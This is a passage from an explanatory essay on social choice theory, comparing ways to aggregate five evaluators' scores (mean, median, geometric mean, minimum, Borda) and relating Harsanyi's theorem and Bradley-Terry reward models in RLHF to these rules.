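The scale gives more weight to people who care relatively little about living longer. Suppose a man and a woman would find blindness equally bad, but she values ten more years of healthy life twice as much as he does. If she would give up two of the ten years to avoid blindness, he would give up four. Blindness then scores 0.8 for her and 0.6 for him, so his loss of 0.4 counts twice as much as her loss of 0.2. An interviewer who has only these answers can't tell whether he dreads blindness more or values extra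 years less. The anchors may also mean different things to different people, since someone who expects to go to heaven imagines being dead differently from an atheist.

Anchors for whole worlds are harder to find. If the organisers set a lifeless world at 0 and the present one at 1, someone who thinks the present world is only just better than a lifeless one would have a tiny denominator in the formula, and so enormous influence. For someone who thinks the lifeless world is better, the denominator would be negative, and the formula would reverse their ranking.

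### Imagining being someone else

In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow discussed judgements of "extended sympathy", such as "it is better to be me in state X than to be you in state Y". A judge could use them to rank the fifteen combinations of five people and three states. She might decide that being Ana in Y is worse than being Eli in X, although Ana's score is 2 and Eli's is 1.

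A ranking like this shows who is worse off, but not by how much. To measure the gaps, the judge could compare gambles, such as an equal chance of being any of the five people in X and the same chance in Y. She has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi thought judges who did this properly would agree, because once they set aside everything that makes people different, the same basic preferences would remain.

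Actual judges are likely to favour people they find easy to understand. A sociable judge might not believe that a hermit is content. If several judges disagree, the organisers have to put the judges' comparisons on one scale, which is the problem they started with. The method also applies only to how good a state is for the people in it. If Eli gave X a 1 because he thinks it unjust to others, imagining being Eli in X doesn't test his judgement.

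### What each comparison permits

The rule the organisers want to use determines how much they need to compare different people's scores. Sen's approach identifies the changes to the scores that would preserve all the meaningful information, then requires the social ranking to stay the same under those changes. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the consequences. The table assumes Arrow's other conditions, including the Pareto principle and independence (now applied to people's scores), and equal treatment of everyone. It ignores ties.

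| What we can compare | Changes that make no difference | Rules permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own ranking | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | None (Arrow) |
| Gaps within each person's scores | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | None (Sen) |
| Levels between people | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Judging a state by one fixed position, such as the worst off (Gevers, Roberts) |
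| Gaps between people | $a u_i + b_i$ | The sum (d'Aspremont and Gevers) |
| Levels and gaps between people | $a u_i + b$ | The sum, the worst off, and some compromises between them |
| Levels, gaps and a shared zero | $a u_i$ | Also sums that give extra weight to people with low scores |

In our example, adding 5 to all of Eli's scores leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect which state has the highest total. But it changes who is worst off in X. The lowest scores for X, Y and Z go from 1, 2 and 5 to 6, 2 and 5, so a rule that ranks states by their lowest score switches from Z to X. If we instead take the logarithm of everyone's original scores, the order of all fifteen stays the same and the worst-off rule still picks Z, but the highest total moves from X to Z.

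Range normalisation seems to need only the gaps within each person's scores, although according to the table no rule can work with those alone. It can do this because it breaks independence, meaning that the position of Y relative to Z depends on what else is on the list, as Ana found.

Roberts shows that being able to compare both levels and gaps still leaves little freedom in choosing an averaging rule. Suppose we think that two people at 10 and 10 are as well off overall as two people at 8 and 14. If only levels and gaps are meaningful, doubling every score and then subtracting 10 makes no meaningful difference, so 10 and 10 must also be as good as 6 and 18. We can't care more about inequality as it gets worse unless the scale has a meaningful zero.

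Adding up scores also requires knowing more than which of two gaps is larger. Eli loses 5 points when we move from Z to X, which is more than anyone else gains. But the others gain 4, 4, 1 and 1, or 10 in total. If we knew only the order of these gaps, we couldn't tell whether the gains outweighed the loss. Roberts points out that economists get round this by using other states to measure the gaps, so states that seem irrelevant help measure them even when they aren't part of the final comparison.

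### Robbins's doubt

In 1938 Lionel Robbins, who had helped to turn economists against comparing different people's satisfaction, repeated a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's doctrine to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think science could prove him wrong. He preferred to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and said this was an ethical principle.

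That is a good reason to be honest about where the scale comes from, but a much weaker reason to refuse to choose one. Without comparisons, the organisers have only the Pareto principle, which still leaves all three states unranked after the corrections. Suppose the world is already heading for Z, and everyone except Eli would prefer X. If the organisers can't compare his loss with the others' gains, his objection is enough to stop the change, even if he cares very little and they care enormously. Like the rule of acting only where idealisations agree, refusing to compare favours whoever likes what is going to happen anyway.

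Some economists compare amounts of money instead. Suppose Ana would pay up to £8,000 to have X rather than Y, and Eli, who is much poorer, would pay up to £600 to have Y rather than X. Ana's scores for X and Y differ by 8 points and Eli's by 6, so each of Ana's points is worth £1,000 and each of Eli's £100. Ana's points therefore get ten times the weight of Eli's, the same ratio as the Brahmin's but based on wealth instead of caste.

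Sen suggested that we could make rough comparisons between people without claiming that they are exact. He thought we could accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost in total. On his approach, the organisers would allow a range of possible scales and rank one state above another only if its sum was higher on all of them.

We can work out how rough the comparisons could be in our example. Suppose nobody's points are worth more than $m$ times anyone else's. Moving from Z to X raises four people's scores by 10 points in total and lowers Eli's by 5, so X must be better if $m$ is below 2. X is also better than Y if $m$ is below 15/7, or about 2.1. Ranking Z above Y requires more precision. Ana and Dita prefer Z by 7 points in total and the others prefer Y by 4, so $m$ has to be below 1.75. The organisers can therefore defend choosing X if they are confident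 that no one's points are worth twice as much as anyone else's, or more.

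## Mean, median, geometric mean or minimum

If the organisers trust the scale enough to count everyone's points equally, they still have to choose an averaging rule. With the corrected scores, the winner depends on which one they choose.

| Averaging rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | X |
| Median | 6 | 7 | 6 | Y |
| Geometric mean | 5.14 | 4.24 | 5.58 | Z |
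| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 5 | Z |

The median is the middle score of the five, the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, and the minimum is the lowest score. The rules disagree mostly because Eli gives X a 1, and without his score X would win under all four.

How much weight his 1 should get depends on what it means. If it is a claim about how he would fare, X leaves one person very badly off, and many people think his loss should count for more than an equal loss to somebody who is doing well. If it is his estimate of how good X is overall, it is the lowest of five estimates and doesn't show that he would be badly off. Taking the minimum would then give each state the score of its most pessimistic evaluator. The minimum and the geometric mean therefore make sense mainly when scores are claims about how each person would fare, while the mean and the median can combine either kind of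 score.

### A family of rules, and one outside it

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all power means, which differ only in a number $\alpha$ that measures aversion to inequality:

$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s score, which must be positive, and $n$ is the number of people. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the ordinary mean. It is undefined at $\alpha = 1$, but the result approaches the geometric mean as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the minimum as $\alpha$ grows without limit. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) credits the economist Hervé Moulin with connecting the three rules in this way.

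A small gain for someone at 2 counts $2^\alpha$ times as much as the same gain for someone at 4, which is equally under the mean ($\alpha = 0$), twice as much under the geometric mean ($\alpha = 1$) and four times as much at $\alpha = 2$. In our example, X wins if $\alpha$ is below about 0.75 and Z wins if it is above. To choose between them, the organisers could ask themselves the most they would take from someone at 8 to raise someone at 2 by a tenth of a point. If the answer is nearly three-tenths of a point or more, they should choose Z.

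Z ranks above Y at every $\alpha$, however strong the aversion to inequality, because its minimum, its mean and the totals of its two, three and four lowest scores are all higher.

The median picks Y because it works differently from a power mean. Its ranking of two states can reverse when someone who scores them equally changes that score, which can't happen with any power mean. Suppose Ana and Ben score one state 3 and 6 and another state 5 and 5, and Chen gives both states the same score. If Chen's score is 1, the medians are 3 and 5, so the second state wins. If Chen's score is 10, the medians are 6 and 5, so the first state wins.

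### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians wanted to add up welfare long before anyone had a good argument for adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied an argument based on how people rank gambles. It needs three assumptions:

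- Each person's ranking of gambles fits expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking does too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the overall ranking, and if someone also finds it better, it is better overall.

The theorem concludes that the overall value of any state $x$ is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x) + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

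The proof is short if everyone agrees on the probabilities:

1. Every gamble gives each person an expected utility. List these as $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$. If two gambles have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so they are equally good overall. The overall value therefore depends only on the list, and we can write it as $f(v)$.
2. Toss a coin to decide between two gambles whose lists are $v$ and $v'$. Everyone's expected utility is now halfway between the two, so the coin toss has the list $(v+v')/2$.
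3. Because the overall ranking also fits expected utility theory, the overall value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of the two gambles. So $f\big((v+v')/2\big) = \big(f(v)+f(v')\big)/2$, and the same holds for any other probability.
4. A function that always behaves like this has no curvature, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. If one person's expected utility can rise while everyone else's stays the same, the third assumption makes that person's weight positive.

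Any extra concern for the worst off would put a curve in $f$, which the third step excludes.

The first step's assumption about indifference may look less compelling than the rule that unanimous strict preferences should prevail. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on aggregating preferences for an AI, derives the assumption from that rule. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but everyone prefers some option C to another option D. Mix a tiny chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B. Everyone prefers the first mixture, so it must be better overall, however tiny the chance. By continuity, B can't be better than A, and swapping C and D shows that A can't be better than B either. Even if the overall ranking slightly violates the Pareto principle, it must still be close to a weighted sum, as *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*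 (2025) proves.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add axioms that do, and arrive at relative utilitarianism. The organisers have already decided to count points equally, so their weighted sum ranks the states as the mean does, with X first.

### Who gets the only dose

Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a treatment and there is only one dose. Their scores are 10 and 0 if Ana gets it and 0 and 10 if Ben does, and these outcomes are equally good overall. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin for the dose is no better than giving it to Ana. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces a line of criticism back to this objection, which Sen developed in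 1970 and Harsanyi answered in 1975.

A reader of the essay on AI gave a more extreme version. One agent wants nearly the whole universe turned into paperclips, and another wants it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. If an AI chooses either outcome outright, the agent who wanted the other is worse off than if they had fought. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance, but an AI whose preferences fit expected utility theory can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

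One reply, which the philosopher John Broome developed, is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over. If Ana and Ben would each score losing the toss 2 and being passed over 0, the toss leads to a total of 12 whoever wins, compared with 10 for giving the dose to Ana outright, so the sum favours the toss. This reply suits the organisers because world states are supposed to be complete descriptions. It doesn't help if the toss is fairer but makes neither person's life better. It also weakens the theorem, because anyone who is always free to redescribe outcomes can make almost any ranking fit expected utility theory.

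Diamond's view faces a difficulty after the toss. Suppose the coin gives the dose to Ana, and Ben asks for another toss. Someone who thinks that tossing a coin is always better than giving Ana the dose outright seems to have a reason to agree, and to agree again after the next toss. The sensible answer is that Ben has had his chance, but this answer, like Broome's reply, makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about.

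### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Suppose we could measure people's welfare directly from 0 to 100, and that everyone is indifferent between a guaranteed 25 and a coin toss between 0 and 100. The square root of welfare is a utility function that fits this preference, because $\sqrt{25} = 5$ is halfway between $\sqrt{0} = 0$ and $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If everyone's choices between gambles follow this pattern, Harsanyi's sum adds up the square roots of people's welfare. A state in which two people have 100 and 0 then scores 10, while one in which both have 36 scores 12. The sum favours the second state because it gives priority to the worse off, whereas a utilitarian would favour the first, which has a total welfare of 100 rather than 72.

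Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote Sen's view that Harsanyi's theorem is "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense". Sen made the point in 1976 with an imaginary conversation in which a speaker says that his welfare numbers come from introspection and have nothing to do with observed choices. Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that using the theorem's utilities to judge policies while refusing to call them welfare would only disguise one's utilitarianism.

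Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were too vague to settle whether one gain was exactly twice another. Gambles give one way to make such comparisons precise, so on her account Harsanyi didn't confuse two quantities that everyone already understood, and the dispute is mostly about words. *Harsanyi's trick* illustrates why the choice of measure matters with the example of ranking travel packages partly by remoteness. Remoteness could be measured as the distance in kilometres or as its logarithm, and no ranking can depend linearly on both.

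Greaves's defence is persuasive about the history of the word, but people sometimes judge the size of a gain without thinking about risk. The mathematician Franz Alt based a measure of utility on such judgements in the 1930s, and there is a parallel theorem for adding up utilities measured this way. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that, where both theorems hold, Alt's measure and the one based on gambles must agree, and concludes that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. Someone who hates risk could reasonably doubt that the two measures agree for them.

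The organisers have stated scores, so they need to check whether the scores can be used as utilities for gambles. If Ana's scores of 10 for X, 2 for Y and 6 for Z are utilities, she should be indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and Y. If she would give up Z only for a gamble with at least a 75% chance of X and Y otherwise, her utility for Z on the same scale is 8. Using 8 instead of 6 would cut X's total lead over Z from 5 points to 3.

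### Priority to the worst off

The minimum is usually associated with John Rawls, although he applied his principle to goods such as income and opportunities, not to scores. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be would protect themselves against the worst position. In our example, they would choose Z, where no score is below 5. Harsanyi had used a similar idea to defend the mean. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five evaluators has an expected score of 6.6 in X and 5.6 in Z. Harsanyi objected to Rawls's principle that a person who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street.

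Many people who reject the mean would still find the minimum too extreme. If four people scored a state 10 and the fifth scored it 4.9, the minimum would rank it below Z. The geometric mean avoids that result but still gives priority to people who are badly off, since raising a score from 1 to 2 increases the geometric mean as much as raising it from 5 to 10. Going from Z to X multiplies Ana's and Ben's scores by 5/3 and Chen's and Dita's by 6/5, but divides Eli's by 6. The product of the five scores falls by a third, so the geometric mean ranks Z above X.

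Harsanyi's theorem implies that every such rule can conflict with unanimous preferences about gambles. Suppose Ana and Ben can have 4 each for certain, or toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But whichever way the coin falls, the minimum and the geometric mean are 0, compared with 4 for the certain option. If the organisers apply either rule to outcomes, they have to refuse a gamble that both Ana and Ben want. Even mild priority leads to the same refusal, since any power mean with $\alpha$ above about 0.24 also ranks the certain option higher.

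A defender can reply that the organisers should work out each person's expected score before applying the rule. The toss is then worth (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) by every rule in the family. This also meets Diamond's objection, because tossing a coin for a single dose ranks above giving it to either person outright.

However, it commits the organisers to choices they will regret. Suppose they could hold a lottery with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Y. The expected scores of Ana, Ben, Chen, Dita and Eli would be 7.6, 9.1, 6.3, 4.8 and 2.8. Their geometric mean is about 5.67, so the lottery beats Z's 5.58. But X and Y both lose to Z, so whatever the result, the organisers will wish they had chosen Z. Unless they have bound themselves to the result, they will then discard it.

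Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, whose argument Greaves cites, would give up the unanimous preference instead. If we knew how the coin would fall, we would know who was going to have 10 and who would have nothing. Someone who cares enough about equality would then choose (4, 4), whether the winner was Ana or Ben. We know this in advance, so we should choose (4, 4) now. On this view, Ana and Ben agree to the toss only because neither knows who will lose. That is a good reason to question their agreement, but it is hard to justify forbidding two adults to take a risk they both want when it harms nobody else.

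Using expected scores also ignores whether people win and lose together. The toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each person an expected score of 5, and so does a toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0), so this method rates them as equally good. But the first toss is certain to leave one person far worse off than the other, so anyone who cares about inequality itself has a reason to prefer the second, which always leaves them equal.

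### The product and its zero point

The geometric mean has a separate justification in the theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash considered two people who can agree on some option or else get the outcome of no agreement. He assumed that the solution is efficient, treats people in symmetrical positions alike, and doesn't change if we rescale one person's utilities or remove options that would not have been chosen. The only solution that satisfies all four conditions is the option with the highest product, and therefore the highest geometric mean, of the two people's gains over no agreement.

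To see why, we can rescale both people's gains so that this option gives each of them 1. No feasible option then has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing in a small chance of it would raise the product above 1. If we enlarge the set to include every pair of gains that adds up to at most 2, it becomes symmetric, so efficiency and equal treatment select (1, 1). Removing the added options doesn't change the solution.

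Peitler and Schlag point out that Nash's solution is not the best option under any overall ranking that fits expected utility theory. A bargainer can accept this more easily than a planner, because two people who reach an agreement needn't share a single ranking of everything that might happen.

In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the idea from bargains to rankings for a whole society. They measured everyone's gains from an "origin", a state as bad for everyone as anyone can imagine. They required the ranking to respect unanimous preferences, treat people and options impartially, change smoothly with people's utilities, and compare any two options only by how people value those two relative to the origin. These conditions again lead to ranking options by the product of people's gains. Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary in this approach, so only the ratios between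 that person's gains are meaningful. Because the ranking treats people alike, doubling one person's gain cancels out halving another's.

Multiplying Eli's scores by ten made Y the winner when the organisers added everyone's scores. If they multiply everyone's scores together instead, the same change multiplies all three states' results by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is useful when organisers are unsure whose points are worth more.

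The ranking by geometric mean, however, depends on where the scale's zero is. If the organisers add 10 to every score, the geometric means become 16.2 for X, 14.8 for Y and 15.6 for Z, so X wins. Adding a little over 1.2 points to every score is enough to put X ahead, so a survey that ran from 2 to 12 instead of 0 to 10 would have produced a different winner. Subtracting 1 from every score reduces Eli's score for X to 0, which makes the product 0 and gives him a veto. None of these shifts changes the ranking by arithmetic mean.

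In a negotiation, the zero is the outcome if the talks fail. For the organisers, that might be the state the world is already heading for. If that state is Y, Chen loses by moving to X, and Ben, Chen and Eli all lose by moving to Z, so Nash's solution can't select either move. Using an imagined worst state as the zero avoids this problem, but the five evaluators might not agree on what it is. An evaluator who imagines a worse one has larger gains in every state, so the differences between his scores for X, Y and Z affect the product less.

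### The median and majority judgement

In *Majority Judgment* (2011), Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki recommend a form of the median for elections. Voters grade each candidate in ordinary words, from "excellent" to "reject", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If two candidates tie, the organisers remove one median grade from each and compare the medians again, using the lower of the two middle grades when the number left is even.

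In our example Y wins with a median of 7, and X and Z tie at 6. To break the tie, we remove a 6 from each, which leaves 1, 6, 10 and 10 for X and 5, 5, 6 and 6 for Z. The lower middle grade is now 6 for X and 5 for Z, so X comes second.

Grades in words suit this method because the median depends only on the order of the grades, so the organisers don't have to decide whether the gap between "good" and "very good" equals the gap between "poor" and "acceptable". However, voters need to mean roughly the same thing by each word.

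Another advantage of the median is that impaired judgement affects it less. If nobody had noticed Dita's fever, her scores would still be 0, 10 and 3, and the median scores would be 6, 7 and 6, the same as after the repair. Under the mean, Y wins if the organisers miss the fever and X if they find it. A few wild scores can't move the median far, which also limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating.

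The median is a good rule for combining evaluations as evidence when a few evaluators make very large errors that the organisers can't identify. If errors are moderate and follow a bell curve, the mean is better, and a large group using the median needs about 57% more people to match its precision. Neither rule corrects an error that most people share.

For claims, the median's resistance to extreme scores becomes a serious fault. Ana and Dita score Y at 2. If they scored it 0 because they would be tortured there, Y's median would still be 7. Peitler and Schlag use an example by Pearce to make a point about irrelevant alternatives, but it also counts against the median. Someone has to choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a long and terrifying death. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth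 recovers. If we score the options by how well each child fares, the first has a very slightly higher median, so a median rule would select it.

Improvements can also leave the median unchanged. Raising both Ana's and Dita's scores for Y from 2 to 6 would help two people and hurt nobody, but the median would stay at 7. Balinski and Laraki designed their method for judging candidates, and a voter who grades the winner "poor" has usually not suffered a catastrophe. The organisers can't assume the same of someone who gives a whole world state a low score.

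### What people think is fair

Moore and colleagues asked online participants in the United States which of three proposals for a local health service was the best compromise. The proposals differed in their effects on three equally large groups, such as how much they lowered the cost of a visit or how many years of life they added. In one case, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saved each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has a much higher product.

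When participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers (54%) favoured the proposal with the highest product and 37 (17%) favoured the one with the highest sum. The rest chose the third proposal. With charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 answers favoured the product and at most 38 favoured the sum. Support for the product rose even with a chart that showed each proposal's total as an area, which should have helped the sum. The researchers also report that people strongly preferred the product to the minimum where the two disagreed.

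The results without charts are quite noisy. When the sum and the product recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers (42%) chose it, and guessing would produce 33%. With charts, the share was at least 64%. Many people evidently struggled with nine numbers at once.

More importantly, these choices may not count against adding up welfare. The first $50 off a medical bill may help someone more than the next $50. A utilitarian who thought the benefit of money grew with its logarithm would pick the proposal with the highest product of dollars, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The same could apply to years of life or minutes of travel. The experiment gives good evidence that people dislike dividing benefits very unequally, but we can't tell from it whether they would still object if the numbers measured welfare. Participants also had to find a compromise,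 which may sound more like finding something every group could accept than finding the best outcome.

Experiments from the 1980s suggest another rule. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups of students agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income they would get. More than three-quarters of the groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income. In our example, this rule picks X if the guaranteed score is 1 or less and Z if it is above 1 and no more than 5. People may find it easier to agree on such a floor than on a value of $\alpha$, though a floor of 5 would rule out a state in which someone scores 4.9 while giving no priority to someone who scores 5.

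The choice between the sum and the product doesn't always matter. Moore and colleagues estimate that the two disagree in 15% of nearly 100,000 cases from a collection of moral dilemmas and the values that bear on them, but in only 0.7% of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. They describe these figures as rough.

### Averaging values for heart transplants

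Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used the mean in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, which sought a policy for allocating donor hearts that reflected people's values. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the whole system rather than individual patients. One such result might have more years of life gained per heart but fewer transplants for people from poor areas. Each person made about 40 comparisons, from which an algorithm estimated the weight that person gave to each of six objectives. The study excluded another 22 people who gave up partway.

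The researchers put everyone's weights on a common scale and took the mean. Years of life gained per donor heart got a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the overall transplant rate 0.12. The transplant rates for two groups of disadvantaged patients got 0.10 and 0.09, and short transport distances got 0.04. In a simulation of nine months of 2019, a policy designed around these weights achieved 95% of the best possible result in hindsight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. These percentages measure success by the averaged weights, so they can't show whether averaging was the right way to combine people's weights.

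Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mean is only one option. It is practical because averaging everyone's weights leads to the same policy as maximising their average utility, and small errors in estimating individual weights don't add up to a larger error in the mean. But it can hide disagreement. The weight on patients whose blood type or antibodies make them hard to match averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. No weight can be negative, so a few people cared about those patients a great deal and most cared little. The median weight would probably be lower.

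Giving priority to the least satisfied respondent would make little sense here. The respondents were judging what would be good for patients, and disliking the resulting policy does not make a respondent badly off. Any priority for the worst off should go to the patients, and the respondents could express it through the weights they gave to survival on the waiting list and to the disadvantaged groups.

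### When the rules agree

The four rules disagree about our five evaluators partly because the organisers used the present Eli's scores. If they count the 9 he would give X after living there, all four rules pick X:

| Averaging rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Median | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 7.98 | 4.24 | 5.58 |
| Minimum | 6 | 2 | 5 |

If they also count Ana's and Dita's adaptation to Y, which would raise both scores to 9, Y's mean is 7.8, its median 7, its geometric mean 7.74 and its minimum 7. X still scores higher on the first three measures, but Y now has the higher minimum.

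## Aggregating when people only compare states in pairs

All of these rules need scores, but many surveys show people two options at a time and record only which one each person prefers. Companies train language models on answers like these. Comparing two options is easier than scoring them, and nobody has to decide what a 7 means, but the answers don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to the other.

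Suppose the organisers had asked the five evaluators only for comparisons. With Chen's and Dita's answers corrected, they would have got:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | Ana, Ben, Dita | Chen, Eli | X wins 3–2 |
| X or Z | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dita | Eli | X wins 4–1 |
| Y or Z | Ben, Chen, Eli | Ana, Dita | Y wins 3–2 |

X beats both Y and Z, so it still comes first. But Y beats Z, although Z has the higher mean, because counting how many people prefer each state ignores how much stronger Ana's and Dita's preferences are. X could also have beaten Z despite having a lower mean. If Ana, Ben, Chen and Dita had scored X only a tenth of a point above Z, they would have given the same answers, but Eli's large preference for Z would have given Z the higher mean.

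### Arrow's theorem

Majorities can also contradict one another. Suppose Ana comes to prefer Z to X, and the organisers ask only three people:

- Ana ranks the states Z, X, Y.
- Ben ranks them X, Y, Z.
- Eli ranks them Y, Z, X.

X beats Y by two to one, Y beats Z by two to one, and Z beats X by two to one. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. If three people picked their rankings at random, they would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6% of the time.

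Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. With at least three options and any finite number of people above one, no rule that works from people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It turns every possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking without cycles.
- It puts A above B whenever everyone does (the Pareto principle).
- It ranks A against B only by how each person ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
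- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the overall ones.

The cycle gives a short proof for three people if the rule must also treat all people and all options alike. With independence, this means a two-to-one vote must have the same effect for every pair. The rule can't rank the majority's choice higher, because the overall ranking would then contain the cycle above, or the minority's choice, because it would contain the same cycle in reverse. So every two-to-one vote must be a tie. Now suppose Ana ranks the states X, Z, Y, Ben ranks them Y, X, Z, and Eli ranks them X, Y, Z. X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, so X must tie with Z, but all three people prefer X to Z. Arrow showed that a rule that treats people or options unequally can't meet the remaining conditions either, unless it makes someone a dictator.

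### The Borda count

The usual response is to give up independence. The Borda count gives a state one point each time an evaluator prefers it to another state. X gets 3 + 4 = 7 points, Y gets 2 + 3 = 5 and Z gets 1 + 2 = 3. Points always produce a ranking, though it may include ties, as in the three-person cycle, where each state gets 3 points.

As with relative utilitarianism, adding states that nobody would choose can change the order of the others. Suppose the organisers add two variants of Z. Everyone thinks the first is slightly worse than Z and the second slightly worse than the first. X now has 15 points, Z has 13 and Y has 11. Z has overtaken Y because all five people prefer Z to its variants, while only three prefer Y to them.

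The Borda count can also fail to choose a state that beats every rival. If three people rank the states X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, then X beats both of the others by three to two, but Y gets 7 points and X gets 6. Someone could defend choosing Y because everybody puts it first or second, while two people put X last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this tendency to favour broadly acceptable options, and reports the standard complaint that it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

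### Fitting one score per option

The best-known way to train language models on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The trainers use these choices to fit a reward model that scores any response. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its original behaviour.

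To get from choices to scores, trainers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the score of option $a$. For two options, this is the Boltzmann model of choice with $\beta$ absorbed into the scores. It adds the important assumption that one set of scores describes everybody, so it treats disagreement between annotators as inconsistency in a single typical person's choices.

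We can fit it to our five evaluators. X beats Y in 60% of the answers, X beats Z in 80%, and Y beats Z in 60%. The scores that make these answers most probable are about 0.58 for X, 0 for Y and −0.58 for Z. They predict rates of 64%, 76% and 64%. Each prediction is off by about four percentage points, but the predicted win rates for each state add up to the observed total, which for X is 64 + 76 = 60 + 80 = 140.

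This holds in general. Suppose the trainers draw both options in each pair independently from a distribution $D$, and let $p(a \succ b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the best fit, every option $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b D(b)\,p(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side is how often $a$ beats a randomly drawn competitor, which is its Borda score with each competitor weighted by how often it is drawn. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every option, so the option with the higher Borda score always gets the higher fitted score.

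Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues brought this result into research on language models, and papers in that field often credit them with it. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, which contains the equation. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated nearly the modern version in 2009.

The result requires enough data to know every win rate, and a reward model that can give each option any score. It also depends on $D$. In the cycle between Ana, Ben and Eli, the three states tie if they appear equally often. If Y appears in most of the comparisons, X comes first, because it beats Y, and Z comes last. If Z appears in most of them, Y comes first. Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore choose the winner of a cycle without changing anyone's answer. With the five corrected evaluators, $D$ makes no difference, because X does best against every opponent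 and Z does worst.

Many companies collect several answers for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. X wins two contests, Y wins one and Z wins none.

### How much a rule can lose

If people choose a little unreliably, the comparisons contain some information about how much they care. Dividing the evaluators' scores by 10 gives utilities between 0 and 1. Suppose each person picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$, using their own utilities. At $\beta = 5$, Ana picks Z over Y 88% of the time, because the gap between them is 0.4 for her. Eli picks Y over Z only 62% of the time, because his gap is 0.1. Over many answers from all five, Z beats Y 54% of the time, in line with the means. At $\beta = 50$, everyone almost always picks the state they prefer,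 so the answers no longer show that Ben, Chen and Eli hardly mind, and Z's share falls to 40%.

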